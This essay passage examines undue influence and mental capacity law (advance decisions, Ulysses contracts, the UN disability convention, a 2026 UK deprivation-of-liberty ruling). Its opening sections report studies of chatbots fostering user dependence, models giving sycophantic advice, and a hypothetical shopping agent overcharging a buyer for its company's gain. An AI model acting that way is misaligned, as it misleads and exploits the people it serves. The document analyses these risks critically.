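In the persuasion experiments, researchers gave the model a goal. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied ordinary use instead. They used software to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025, to find those that could lead someone to form false beliefs, make value judgements that were not her own, or act in ways that did not fit her values.

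Severe cases were rare. The most common severe risk, that of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software.

In many of these cases, the user asked the model to take over. Some people repeatedly asked what to say to a partner and apparently sent the model's words unchanged. Some called it "Master" and asked permission for everyday decisions. A few came back regretting a message they had sent and said "it wasn't me". This is closer to presumed than to actual undue influence, because people followed the model out of trust and were not threatened.

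People also rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk higher than average, so a company that trained its models on such ratings could unintentionally encourage dependence. Conversations in which people visibly regretted acting on the model's words got lower ratings.

These figures are rough. Anthropic was studying its own product, and a Claude model did the classifying. Its ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but this is a lenient check on a four-level scale. The researchers saw only single conversations, so they could not follow what most people did next. Tappin's *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* asks what would have happened without the chatbot. Someone who lets Claude write a message to her boyfriend might otherwise have let a domineering friend write it.

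### Applying the doctrine to a chatbot

Legal scholars have begun to ask whether undue influence covers AI advisers. Paterson and Bant note in *The undue influence of AI assistants, agents and companions* (2026) that judges have generally applied the doctrine between humans, whereas AI is not sentient and pursues purposes that humans set. Marks argues in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* that companies market AI systems as advisers, therapists and companions, and that these systems cultivate the trust and vulnerability on which the law of fiduciaries (people who must put another's interests first) depends.

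It helps to ask who gains from an adviser's influence. Clare Huntington, a law professor interviewed in Columbia Law School's *Professor Clare Huntington ’96 on AI Companions*, says that someone with an AI companion is really in a relationship with a technology company. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) describes a hypothetical shopping agent that finds an item at $425 but buys it at $450 because the agent's company has a deal with the seller. The buyer may never learn about the cheaper offer.

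Suppose the widow has consulted a chatbot about her money for three years, and it persuades her to put £180,000 into a fund run by the chatbot's owner. A court would reason much as it would about the human adviser. Her chat history would help to prove that she trusted the chatbot, and the size of the investment might call for an explanation, which the company would have to provide. The company could not defend itself merely by saying that software has no bad intentions, because a court can find undue influence without finding a wrongful act.

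The doctrine fits less well if nobody profits. If the chatbot persuades her to stop speaking to her son, there is no gift or contract to undo. Other laws have gaps too. Tech Policy Press' *UK laws do not provide effective protection from chatbot harms* finds that the law covers four scenarios poorly, including one in which an AI companion gradually makes a user's politics more intolerant. The EU's AI Act bans certain manipulative practices, but only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm.

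### When the second adviser is like the first

The traditional remedy would be for the widow to consult someone else. But *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026) notes that people without legal training often either do not check a chatbot's legal advice or check it with another chatbot. If AI systems become much better advisers than any human, a second chatbot may be the only adviser good enough to find a mistake.

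A rival company would at least have no reason to make its chatbot recommend the first company's fund. Models can also give different advice, as two OpenAI models did in the pension experiment after receiving identical information. But models can share faults. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes research in which several models gave more sycophantic advice than humans did. If the widow tells the second chatbot how much she likes the fund, it may agree with her for the same reason the first did. And if she habitually does what chatbots tell her, she may simply obey the second one too.

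A human solicitor could still help, even if he knew far less about investments than either chatbot. Under *Etridge* he has to find out who profits, what she would have left and whether she could get the money out, and make sure she knows that she may refuse. He does not have to approve the investment. This protects her only while he can understand the consequences without asking a chatbot.

Nicholls said a solicitor who could not get the information he needed from the bank should refuse to confirm that he had advised the wife. A similar rule could stop large, irreversible transfers to an AI adviser's owner unless someone independent could explain them, though it would also block some good investments. The law could also give clients time to withdraw, or forbid such owners to profit from the advice. Neither measure would require a second adviser as capable as the first.

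These rules would not apply to an adviser that was honest, accurate and had nothing to gain. The best evidence that the widow was still deciding for herself might then be her chat history with the adviser. In the pension experiment, 81% of people changed their portfolios after seeing the recommendation, but those who did typically made only about half of the suggested change. If three years of chats showed that the widow had questioned the advice, changed parts of it and sometimes rejected it, a court would have good reason to treat her decision as her own. Constant agreement would be harder to interpret, because it could mean either that she had stopped thinking or that the advice had always been good.

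## Advance decisions and Ulysses contracts

People sometimes want to settle a choice before illness or another person's influence can change their minds. Sections 24 to 26 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* let an adult with capacity make an advance decision, which is a refusal of treatment that applies if she later loses capacity.

Suppose the 83-year-old widow decides, while she still has capacity, that she does not want antibiotics through a drip once she no longer recognises her son, even if she will die without them.

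### How to refuse treatment in advance

She must say which treatment she is refusing and may say in what circumstances, and she can use ordinary language. She would not need to put a refusal of most treatments in writing, but because this one could kill her, it must be written and must state that it applies even if her life is at risk. She must sign it, or have someone sign for her in her presence, and a witness must sign too.

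A clear wish may not be binding if these formalities are not met. *Advance Decisions* (Ruck Keene, 2026) describes a man, D, who was frightened before a cancer operation in 2011 and gave his sister-in-law a signed letter refusing invasive treatment that would only prolong a greatly reduced life. He then suffered severe brain damage in hospital. Nobody had witnessed the letter, so it did not bind his doctors.

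If the widow later develops pneumonia, her doctors have three questions to answer under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*:

| Question | The answer is no if |
|---|---|
| Does an advance decision exist? | She was under 18 or lacked capacity when she made it. |
| Is it valid? | She withdrew it while she had capacity, later gave an attorney power over the same treatment, or did anything else "clearly inconsistent" with its remaining her fixed decision. |
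| Does it apply now? | She still has capacity to decide, the treatment or circumstances are not the ones she specified, the formalities for a life-sustaining treatment are missing, or there are reasonable grounds to think that something she did not foresee would have changed her mind. |

If all three answers are yes, her refusal has the same force as if she had capacity and were refusing now. Ruck Keene cites the case of Brenda Grant, whom a hospital fed artificially for 22 months against her advance decision. The hospital trust paid her family £45,000.

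When there is doubt, the Act favours treatment. A doctor who treats a patient is liable only if he was satisfied that a valid and applicable refusal existed, and he may keep the patient alive while a court decides.

The presumption of capacity is also weaker for advance decisions. In the 2012 case of E, the woman with severe anorexia, Mr Justice Jackson held that a court should not uphold a refusal of life-sustaining treatment if the evidence of her capacity when she made it is "doubtful or equivocal". Ruck Keene defends this partly on the wording of the presumption, which concerns whether a person "lacks" capacity now, not whether she lacked it years ago. He thinks that once someone has raised a proper doubt, whoever relies on the refusal should have to show that the person had capacity when she made it. The widow already has Alzheimer's disease, so she would be wise to ask a doctor to record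 her capacity when she signs. Many people resent that advice because the Act does not require an assessment, but she will be unable to defend the document by the time anyone questions it.

A person can use an advance decision only to refuse treatment. They may also write down treatments they would like, but doctors must consider those wishes and do not have to follow them. When doctors treat mental disorder under the Mental Health Act 1983, they can override most advance refusals. They can override a refusal of electroconvulsive therapy only in an emergency.

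### When later conduct undoes the refusal

The case is fairly easy when a person changes religion before losing capacity. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes* use a former Jehovah's Witness as their example of inconsistent conduct. In a 2003 case, a woman who had refused blood as a Jehovah's Witness converted to Islam.

Conduct is harder to weigh once a person has lost capacity and can no longer withdraw the refusal. Ruck Keene points out that if such conduct never counted, doctors might have to withhold treatment from a patient who was begging for it. Christie (2019), in *Advance decisions, dementia and subsequent inconsistent behaviour*, called for greater clarity in the law. Two years later, in *Re PW*, Mr Justice Poole held that a court may consider what a person said, as well as what they did, before or after losing capacity. He added that the inconsistency with the refusal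 must be clear, and that a judge should not strain to find it. In an earlier case, another judge thought that a woman's fleeting statements that she would accept treatment would not have undone her refusal.

If the widow tells the nurses day after day that she wants medicine to make her better, a judge could find her refusal invalid, but if she only seems to enjoy her lunch and the garden, that is probably not clear enough to invalidate it. Her son might argue instead that she never foresaw being happy with dementia, and would have decided differently if she had. Ruck Keene warns that this kind of argument comes "perilously close" to replacing her autonomy with paternalism.

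She cannot prevent the argument by adding a sentence telling doctors to ignore whatever she does later. E's document contained such a sentence, and Jackson said he would have held it invalid.

### Asking to be overruled

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he tells his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas to be released. In a Ulysses contract, a person likewise asks others to override what she says later. Psychiatrists call the medical version a self-binding directive. An advance decision is a refusal of treatment made beforehand, whereas someone who makes a self-binding directive requests treatment or hospital admission beforehand because she expects to refuse it when she needs it. According to *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, a German interview study, she also cannot revoke the directive in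 the circumstances for which she wrote it.

These directives mainly interest people whose illness comes and goes. Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, analysed a 2017 survey sent to 20,134 people on a British charity's mailing list. Of the 932 respondents who reported a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, 719 (77%) thought a self-binding statement was a good idea, 13% were undecided and 10% were against. The researchers then studied the reasons given by 565 of them, 82% of whom were in favour:

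| Reason or concern | In favour (463) | Undecided (37) | Against (65) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illness distorts my thinking | 89% | 22% | 12% |
| My thinking when ill is still valid | 2% | 14% | 40% |
| Problems with writing or applying the directive | 14% | 97% | 51% |
| Harm to rights, autonomy or self-respect | under 1% | 19% | 40% |

One supporter, who already let staff detain them if necessary, wrote that this "gives back the power to me". An opponent wrote, "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human". Practical worries included plans going out of date.

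Many supporters knew compulsion first-hand, since 36% of them had been detained at least once, compared with 25% of opponents. But only 5.6% of the people on the mailing list completed a questionnaire, and most who explained their views were white British women. The wording may also have raised support. The question began with the claim that some people thought the statement was a good idea. It then asked whether staff should respect someone's care plan "even if they no longer agree with it", without mentioning force, so a person could say yes while thinking of a plan to stay at home.

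### The Dutch law

The Netherlands has had a law on self-binding directives since 2008, and a new law replaced the original in 2020. *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, a comparison of three European countries, sets out the current requirements. A patient must be at least 16, write the directive with the professional who treats her, and have an independent doctor assess her capacity. She must describe the circumstances in which staff should treat her against her will, the treatment, its maximum length and when it must stop.

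*Autonomy and compulsory care in the Netherlands* explains that, without a directive, a Dutch judge can authorise compulsory care only if a mental disorder creates a risk of harm and nothing milder will work. A directive is meant to allow help sooner. Van Melle and Scholten (2023) interviewed seven patients who had directives, 13 professionals and a policy expert. One patient explained that without a directive, staff could not admit them in time, because "I just don't reach that level" of danger. Several interviewees also thought that writing the directive had improved relations between patients and staff.

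Very few Dutch patients have a Ulysses contract, and courts rarely order care on the basis of one. Getting legal authorisation can take more than four weeks, which defeats the purpose of acting early. Professionals put the researchers in touch with the patients, so people with bad experiences may be missing from the study.

### Advance choice documents in England and Wales

Parliament chose a weaker measure, the advance choice document, in section 44 of the *Mental Health Act 2025*. A person with capacity can use this document to record decisions, wishes or feelings about psychiatric admission and treatment, for use if she later lacks capacity on the matter. NHS bodies must make information about these documents available and help people they consider appropriate to write one. A patient can ask for early admission in the document, but section 44 creates no new power to admit her by force.

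Section 13 of the *Mental Health Act 2025* gives more weight to refusals. Doctors will need a "compelling reason" and a certificate from an independent doctor before giving a detained patient medicine that she has validly refused in advance or is refusing now with capacity. They will have a compelling reason if there is no appropriate alternative or if she has also refused every alternative. A patient who rejects all antipsychotics therefore gains mainly a second opinion, and the section gives more protection to one who rejects a particular drug but accepts another suitable one. Doctors can still act without these safeguards in some urgent cases.

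Sections 13 and 44 do not appear to be in force. The official text marks section 44 as prospective. Neither section is among those that Mental Health Law and Policy's *Mental Health Act resources* lists as taking effect in February 2026, or the two more that Mental Health Law Online's *Legislation. Mental Health Act 2025 (Commencement No. 1) Regulations 2026* (2026) lists from April. NHS Providers, which represents NHS trusts, expects the first significant reforms to come in 2028 and the whole process to take about a decade.

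### Margo

In 1991 an American medical student, Andrew Firlik, described a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom he called Margo. She read mysteries, though her place in the book jumped around from day to day. She painted much the same picture over and over and loved peanut butter and jelly sandwiches. Firlik thought she was one of the happiest people he had known.

In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined that Margo had, years earlier and with full capacity, signed a document refusing treatment for any life-threatening illness she developed after getting Alzheimer's disease. In his example, she now has pneumonia, which antibiotics would cure.

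Dworkin thought respect for Margo's autonomy required others to follow the document. He distinguished experiential interests, such as enjoying a sandwich, from critical interests, which concern what makes a person's life as a whole a good one. A woman may think that ending her life in dementia would make it worse as a whole, even if she enjoyed each day. In his view, autonomy matters because it lets people shape their lives according to their own character and convictions. He thought Margo could no longer do that, so only her earlier decision counted as an exercise of autonomy. He accepted that there might be other reasons to treat her, but thought doing so would violate her autonomy.

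The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995). She doubted that most people see their lives as stories that need the right ending, since many take each day as it comes. She also thought that people who sign such documents know too little about dementia. A patient who refuses an operation today can ask questions and think again, whereas Margo can't reconsider now that she has dementia and its effects on her are known. Dresser thought others should consider Margo's present interests, and Margo plainly benefits from being alive.

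Dresser's point about ignorance is strong when a refusal depends on a prediction, because healthy people can be wrong about how miserable an illness will make them, as the study of people with locked-in syndrome suggested. If the widow refuses antibiotics because she expects dementia to terrify her, but she turns out to be content, her reason for refusing no longer applies. English law allows for this under the rule on unforeseen circumstances. But if she refuses because she does not want to live on as someone who cannot recognise her son, her contentment does not contradict anything she believed. She should therefore write down her reasons as well as her refusal.

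### Whether Margo is the same person

Dworkin also assumes that the woman who signed the document and the woman with pneumonia are the same person. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit gave reasons to question how much being the same person matters. He argued that what matters in survival is psychological links: memories, intentions, beliefs and traits of character that last over time. He called the direct links connectedness, and an overlapping chain of strong links continuity.

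Psychological continuity can persist while connectedness fades. Suppose a woman keeps 99.9% of her memories and traits from each day to the next and loses the rest at random. She is almost unchanged between any two consecutive days, so continuity is preserved. But after ten years she keeps only 0.999³⁶⁵⁰, or about 2.6%, of what she started with. If the right to decide for a later self depends on connectedness, her advance decision has little authority by then. Dresser used this argument, though her case does not depend on it.

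One objection to the view that dementia makes Margo a new person is that her savings would then belong to someone who no longer existed and her children would be strangers to her. Few people would accept that. Parfit could answer that connectedness is a matter of degree, so the document loses authority gradually and Margo can keep her savings. But then an advance decision about dementia would be weakest when the dementia was worst, which is when the person who made it most wanted it to apply. A society that wants people to be able to plan for dementia has a reason to treat them as one person throughout, even if Parfit is right about what identity consists of.

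### The coffee and the sedative

Dutch doctors and judges faced a real conflict of this kind. Dutch law allows a doctor to end a patient's life on the basis of an earlier written request if the patient can no longer express her will. The doctor must also be satisfied that the patient is suffering unbearably with no prospect of improvement.

A woman who learned in 2012 that she had Alzheimer's disease wrote that she wanted euthanasia rather than life in a home for people with dementia. In 2015 she revised this statement and wrote that she wanted euthanasia when she herself thought the time was right. By 2016 she was 74, living in a nursing home and often distressed. She frequently said she wanted to die, but at other times said it was too soon.

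Her doctor consulted two independent doctors, who agreed that the legal requirements were met. In April 2016 the doctor put a sedative in the woman's coffee without telling her. As the doctor was giving the lethal drug, the woman moved as if to get up, and her family held her while the doctor finished.

Prosecutors charged the doctor, and a court in The Hague cleared her in 2019. The Dutch Supreme Court upheld that result in April 2020. It ruled that a doctor may follow a written request from someone with advanced dementia if the request covers that situation and the other legal conditions are met. The doctor may interpret the request in light of what else is known about the patient's intentions, and need not ask the patient to confirm it if the patient can't understand the question. But the doctor must take account of behaviour or words suggesting that this is not the condition the patient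 had in mind. The judges also allowed a doctor to give a sedative beforehand if the patient might become agitated.

The ruling gives the earlier decision much of the authority that Dworkin wanted, but the requirement of unbearable suffering protects the present interests that Dresser cared about. A Dutch doctor could not lawfully kill Margo while she was content, even if she had requested it in an advance directive.

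The 2016 case is troubling even on Dworkin's view. The woman's later document left the timing to her own judgement, so one could read it as a request for euthanasia only when she asked for it. Following her earlier values might then have meant waiting, and she had sometimes said it was too soon. Dresser's approach does not clearly rule out what the doctor did, because the woman was suffering, but it would give more weight to her remarks and to her attempt to get up. That movement may have been only a reflex that revealed nothing about her wishes, but the people holding her could not be sure. The secrecy is harder to defend than the decision to follow her document, because it removed a last chance to see how she would respond.

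### When the later self still has capacity

Dworkin's argument for following Margo's document depends on her having lost the ability to shape her own life. He accepted that doctors should give blood to a Jehovah's Witness who had refused it in advance but asked for it while still competent. The result is the same in English law, because an advance decision does not apply while the person has capacity to decide about the treatment. The widow could also withdraw hers just by saying so.

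The difficult cases involve Ulysses contracts. Suppose a man with bipolar disorder has learned that his manic episodes begin with a week of sleeping three hours a night and planning new businesses. He has usually spent his savings by the time he loses capacity, so he writes a directive asking staff to admit him at the first signs. When the signs appear, he can still explain the risks, weigh them and refuse admission.

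The man has a good reason to want his directive enforced. He knows how his episodes go, and if he has regretted every one, his judgement when well has been more reliable than his judgement during an episode. Present bias gives people without any illness a similar reason to bind themselves. But Dworkin's reason for preferring Margo's earlier self does not apply here, because the man had capacity when he wrote the directive and still has it when he refuses admission. He may also have learned something since writing it, such as that his last hospital stay made him worse.

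Parfit imagined a similar conflict without any illness. A young Russian socialist, who will inherit land, signs a document giving it to the peasants. The document can be revoked only with his wife's consent, and he makes her promise to refuse if he ever loses his ideals and asks her to revoke it. When he does ask in middle age, she may feel that she owes her promise to the young man and that her middle-aged husband cannot release her from it. Her refusal is easier to defend than enforcing a psychiatric directive, because the peasants will benefit and nobody has to lock her husband up. Ordinary contracts also bind people who later change their minds, but usually because someone else has relied on them, and a court will normally order payment rather than hold anyone by force.

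The survey offers little support for overriding a capable person. Gergel and colleagues found that most respondents seemed to assume they would have lost capacity before anyone enforced the directive. Only 12 mentioned concerns about confirming that loss. The researchers took this as evidence that loss of capacity is usually obvious to people who have experienced it. It may be less obvious to a psychiatrist meeting someone in the first week of an episode.

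Under British mental health law, doctors can already detain people on grounds of mental disorder and risk, whether or not they have capacity. If the man does not meet those criteria, his directive can still be useful without being binding. The warning signs he listed are a good reason to assess his capacity at once and again the next day. He could also have arranged in advance for his sister to hold his bank cards, and for a nurse he trusts to visit and read him what he wrote.

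## What people keep when they fail the test, or when there is no test

Someone who loses capacity without planning for it usually still has wishes and can often express them. Under the MCA, whoever decides for her must consider those wishes but may override them in her best interests. A UN committee thinks nobody should have this power over a disabled adult, and wants countries to stop using capacity tests to take decisions away from people. The UK Supreme Court has kept the test, but ruled in June 2026 that a person who fails it can still consent to confinement.

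### The case against capacity tests

Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities gives disabled people legal capacity on an equal basis with everyone else. In *General comment No. 1 (2014)*, the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which monitors the convention, interprets this to mean that everyone has legal capacity simply by being human, so a lack of mental capacity cannot justify taking it away. Unlike Rawls's argument for equal liberty, the committee's argument does not require people to have a minimum level of ability.

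The Committee rejects the outcome, status and functional approaches. It objects to the functional approach because states apply it in a discriminatory way to disabled people, and because it rests on the assumption that an assessor can accurately judge what goes on in another person's mind.

The complaint about discrimination fits the MCA fairly well. Under section 2, people lack capacity only if they have an impairment, so a healthy man who cannot follow a loan agreement keeps the right to sign it, while a woman with a brain injury who understands just as little may lose hers. Ireland's law avoids this by not requiring a diagnosis. But the Committee also objects to laws that discriminate in effect, and most people who fail any capacity test will be disabled. Defenders of such tests can point out that an eyesight test for drivers also mainly excludes disabled people, and is fair because drivers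 need to see. Similarly, a person needs some understanding of a decision to make it. But failing a capacity test can have worse consequences than losing a driving licence, since the 83-year-old widow could lose her home.

Some evidence supports the complaint about accuracy. Five experienced doctors agreed little more often than chance about the capacity of patients with mild Alzheimer's disease. But assessors agreed much better about other groups, so the evidence supports caution in borderline cases more than it supports abolishing the test. The Committee's own approach also requires someone to judge another person's mind. If nobody can establish what a person wants, even after significant efforts, the Committee would have others act on the "best interpretation" of her will and preferences instead of her best interests.

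### Support instead of substitution

The Committee wants supported decision-making to replace arrangements in which someone else decides. *Supported Decision Making in South America* (Vásquez Encalada, Bialik and Stober, 2021) traces the idea to Canada, where a disability association published its first principles in 1992. According to *Experiences and perceptions of everyday decision-making*, the person chooses someone to help her decide but has the final say. A supporter might explain a tenancy agreement in simple words or tell a bank clerk what the person's gestures mean.

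The MCA also requires practicable help with making a decision, but it allows someone else to decide if that help fails. The Committee thinks a country that keeps substitute decision-makers breaches Article 12, even if it also offers support.

Suppose the widow can no longer remember her falls and counts on her late husband to help her up. A friend she has chosen as her supporter could remind her what happened, and arrange a carer and an alarm pendant. If she still refused to move, she would stay. The Committee accepts that people have a right to take risks and make mistakes, and it opposes forced psychiatric treatment, even in a crisis. JB would be free to look for a sexual partner, perhaps with lessons about consent as support. The criminal law would have to protect women from him as it does from other men.

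The Committee also wants people to choose when their advance directives take effect, and no one should have to assess their capacity first. The man with bipolar disorder could write that his should take effect after he has slept only three hours a night for a week. But the Committee also requires respect for his decisions in a crisis, so it is hard to see how staff could enforce the directive if he then refused to go to hospital.

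### Peru, Colombia and Spain

Several countries have changed their laws to reflect these ideas. Peru amended its civil code in September 2018 to end interdiction, under which a court took away a person's legal capacity. Colombia abolished guardianship in 2019 and replaced it with supported decision-making. Spain passed a law in June 2021 that ended court declarations of incapacity.

Spain did not go as far as the Committee wanted. Notin's *Publicada la ley que pone fin a las incapacitaciones judiciales* explains that a Spanish court can still appoint a curator, whose main job is to assist the disabled person. In exceptional cases, the court can also let the curator act for her. This lets courts deal with cases where support is not enough, but it also makes it easier for judges to continue as before. Two years after the reform, disability organisations said in Notin's *Un cambio trascendental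 en décadas* that some judgments still imposed unnecessary controls, but they gave no figures.

Other rules can also lag behind a new civil code. *Governance of research involving people with psychosocial disabilities* notes that Peru's 2017 regulation on clinical trials still required a legal representative to consent for participants who could not decide for themselves. Researchers who followed the regulation would break the new civil code, and those who wanted to avoid the conflict might exclude these people from trials.

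### What studies have found

Vásquez Encalada and her colleagues examined small pilot projects in Colombia (23 participants), Peru (20) and Argentina (16). In Peru, people with intellectual disabilities generally reported more autonomy, but many struggled to reach their goals because they lacked effective support. In Colombia, some participants became more confident about speaking up, and families changed how they helped.

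These projects cannot show how well the new laws work. The Colombian and Peruvian pilots began before their countries' reforms, and few of the decisions they dealt with had legal consequences. None of the three projects included people with higher support needs, who are the hardest cases for anyone proposing to abolish substitute decision-making.

*Supported Decision‐Making Interventions in Mental Healthcare* (Francis, Hazelton and Wilson, 2024) reviewed 140 articles about ways of involving patients in planning their treatment. The clearest benefit came from helping patients write crisis plans or advance directives, which reduced involuntary admissions in three of five controlled studies. Nine of eleven controlled studies found no significant difference in hospital admissions overall.

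Some results were less encouraging. After one psychiatric intensive care unit introduced care plans, staff put patients in seclusion a third as often, but for much longer each time. In an audit of another scheme, 4 of 13 patients who went into hospital with a joint crisis plan experienced coercion that they had explicitly rejected in their plans.

The review is good evidence for offering support, but it does not show what would happen if a country abolished compulsion. The studies counted involuntary admissions, so they must have been done where the law still allowed compulsion.

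### When the person's own words may not be her will

Freeman and colleagues (2015), in *Reversing Hard Won Victories in the Name of Human Rights*, warned that the Committee's interpretation could harm the disabled people it is meant to protect by threatening their rights to health, liberty, justice and even life. For example, if the law did not allow a psychotic man to be treated against his will or diverted from the criminal courts, he might end up in prison.

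The Committee says that forced psychiatric treatment is ineffective and has caused many patients deep pain and trauma. If so, that is a serious argument against much of psychiatry's use of force, but it does not apply to every kind of treatment. Suppose the widow is delirious with pneumonia, thinks the nurse is poisoning her and pulls out the drip. Antibiotics will probably cure her, and she has always wanted to live when she was well.

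A supporter of the Committee could say that the best interpretation of her will is that she wants treatment. But the Committee allows such an interpretation only when nobody can establish what a person wants, and she is clearly refusing. If her doctors follow her refusal, she may die because of a delusion that would have passed in a few days. If they decide that the refusal does not express her real will, they are assessing her mind again. This dilemma is the strongest objection to having no test.

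John Dawson, a New Zealand legal scholar, interpreted the convention less strictly in *A Realistic Approach to Assessing Mental Health Laws' Compliance with the UNCRPD* (2015). He argued that a law may treat people differently if there is a good enough reason, so a carefully limited capacity test need not be discriminatory. Scholten and Gather (2018), in *Adverse Consequences of Article 12*, proposed combining the two approaches. Professionals would have to offer support first, and someone else could decide only if the person still could not.

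The MCA already has roughly this structure, so the Committee's supporters can fairly ask what would change. Their best evidence is that assessors often fail to provide the support. A stricter duty to provide it, and to follow the person's wishes unless there was a very strong reason not to, would answer much of their criticism without leaving the delirious widow untreated. It would not satisfy the Committee, but Stavert (2021), in *Supported Decision-Making and Paradigm Shifts*, notes that people still disagree about whether equality requires abolishing substitute decision-making completely.

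### The acid test

The other development concerns people whom the law already treats as lacking capacity. Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights lets a state deprive someone of liberty only by a lawful procedure, and entitles that person to a speedy court decision. The European Court of Human Rights finds a deprivation of liberty when a person is confined, has not validly consented to the confinement, and the state is responsible for it.

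*The Discipline of Reasons* (Wells, 2026) recounts how an English hospital kept an autistic man, HL, without formal authority because he did not resist. In 2004 the European Court of Human Rights held that this violated Article 5. Parliament responded with the Deprivation of Liberty Safeguards, which apply in hospitals and care homes. The safeguards require independent assessors to check whether the confinement is justified, give the person a representative, and allow the Court of Protection to review the case.

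In *P v Cheshire West and Chester Council* (2014), the Supreme Court decided who needed such protection. One of the people in the case, known as MIG, was happy in a foster placement. Another, MEG, lived in a small NHS home, where she took tranquillisers and staff sometimes physically restrained her. Most of the justices adopted an "acid test": whether the person was under continuous supervision and control and was not free to leave. Lady Hale wrote that "a gilded cage is still a cage". Contentment made no difference, because someone who lacked capacity to decide where to live could not validly consent to confinement.

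The number of applications rose dramatically. Each one gave someone an independent check, but many people who were settled and had no complaint also had to be assessed.

### The ruling of June 2026

Northern Ireland's health minister wanted to revise the code of practice so that people aged 16 and over who lacked capacity could consent to confinement by expressing their wishes and feelings. He had no power to do this if it was incompatible with the European Convention, so the Attorney General for Northern Ireland asked the Supreme Court whether it was. The British health secretary joined the case and urged the justices to reject the acid test altogether.

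On 2 June 2026 all seven did so. According to the press summary of the UK Supreme Court's *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* (2026), the Strasbourg court had never used an acid test. Judges must instead consider the person's whole situation, including the type, duration, effects and purpose of the restrictions, how staff apply them and how normal the setting is. In borderline cases, they can compare the situation with imprisonment in a cell.

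The justices also held that valid consent under Article 5 is different from mental capacity. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West* reproduces the test, under which a person can consent if she is conscious of her surroundings, has a basic understanding of her living circumstances, can express a view about them and shows that she accepts them. She does not have to weigh the alternatives.

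The justices' main reason was respect for the person. Hall (2026), in *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland*, quotes their view that whether someone feels detained or at home is "a basic aspect of human experience". A woman who cannot compare two care packages may still know whether she is happy where she lives, and they saw no good reason to disregard her opinion.

Three charities, Mind, Mencap and the National Autistic Society, opposed the change, telling the court that it is often very hard to know what a person with a profound disability wants. The justices accepted this, but thought it wrong to ignore everyone's views just because some people could not communicate theirs. They therefore set a rule that "where there is serious doubt, no inference of valid consent should be drawn." They also said that mere compliance may not be enough to show consent, and that it carries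 less weight if staff have given the person sedatives that could suppress objections.

The ruling took effect immediately across the UK. In *The Attorney General for Northern Ireland's Reference (Deprivation of Liberty)*, Kelly, Butler-Cole and Ruck Keene (2026) explain that nobody can appeal it to Strasbourg, because it did not decide any individual's rights and so had no victim. They also point to a passage in the ruling suggesting that if someone cannot express any view, the person with authority to decide for her might sometimes consent on her behalf. If later judges accept that, some people could lose the safeguards without having shown any acceptance.

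### What a yes and a no can do

Suppose the widow now lacks capacity to decide where to live. She is in a care home where staff supervise her all day and will not let her leave.

| Approach | She seems content | She objects |
|---|---|---|
| *Cheshire West* (2014 to June 2026) | Independent checks | Independent checks, but others may keep her there |
| UK law since June 2026 | Probably no independent checks under Article 5 | Probably independent checks, but others may keep her there |
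| The UN Committee | She stays by choice, with support | Nobody may keep her there |

The Committee and the Supreme Court both give weight to what the widow says. Under the Committee's approach, she would be able to leave the care home if she refused to stay. Under the Supreme Court's approach, she has enough understanding to consent to living there, and her consent can end the independent checks. But she doesn't have enough understanding to decide to leave, so her refusal only helps to bring those checks in.

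That difference is not necessarily inconsistent, because leaving could kill her, while staying happily where she is may do her no harm. But if her "yes" is a mistake, or if staff misread it, fewer people will have a chance to notice.

This is the charities' main objection. They say in Mind's *‘The biggest rollback of disability rights in a generation’* that the ruling removes independent checks, advocacy and automatic access to legal aid, and makes abuse easier to hide. They think it could affect hundreds of thousands of people. MEG's case shows why they are worried. The justices thought she had been happy enough to give valid consent, despite the tranquillisers, the restraint and her occasional outbursts.

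Wells argues that the ruling removes the trigger for review, because if the widow has consented, there is no deprivation of liberty to justify to a court. He compares her with three destitute men who kept the protection of Article 5 even though they had capacity and had asked the Belgian police to detain them.

The justices replied that protecting vulnerable people was not a good reason to stretch the meaning of detention. Local Government Lawyer's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West judgment on deprivations of liberty* quotes them as saying that this "puts the cart before the horse", because other laws and rights also protect people in care. For example, councils must review care plans and investigate suspected abuse, though the council that reviews a plan may also have arranged it. In a case about twin sisters, a barrister argued that the right to private life required a check by someone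 independent of the state. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Article 8 protections after AGNI* (2026) reports that Judge Burrows rejected this argument, relying on existing legal duties such as review and advocacy.

### Reading acceptance

The rule on serious doubt works only if someone notices the doubt. The UK government's guidance *UK Supreme Court 2026 judgment on what constitutes a deprivation of liberty* (2026) tells staff to ask how they know what a person understands and wants, not whether she is compliant. It warns that she may fear the consequences of complaining or may not want to be a burden. It says staff who are unsure should refer her case to the council or the Court of Protection. The Northern Ireland Department of Health's *Interim Guidance for Practitioners in relation to Deprivation of Liberty* (2026) also requires clear evidence of consent and a review of the care plan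 at least once a year.

This is sensible advice, but the care home's staff will often be the first to decide whether there is any doubt. They see the widow every day, so they may know her moods better than a visitor. They also have a motive to take her silence for contentment, much as a doctor has little reason to question the capacity of a patient who agrees with him.

Even an independent assessor can misjudge whether someone is being deprived of their liberty. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Experiencing the ‘necessary element’ of coercion* (2026) describes a care home resident, TW, who had repeatedly objected to her placement. A very experienced assessor who had been unable to meet her concluded that the placement did not deprive her of her liberty. A social worker gave fuller evidence, and at the hearing the council no longer took a side.

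Restrictions can also seem milder in homely surroundings. Judge Burrows found that AR, a 25-year-old man with learning disabilities and autism, was not confined, partly because he would need close supervision wherever he lived. But Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *AGNI* (2026) also quotes the judge's warning that very restrictive care might fall outside Article 5 because the windows have no bars and staff use the language of a home.

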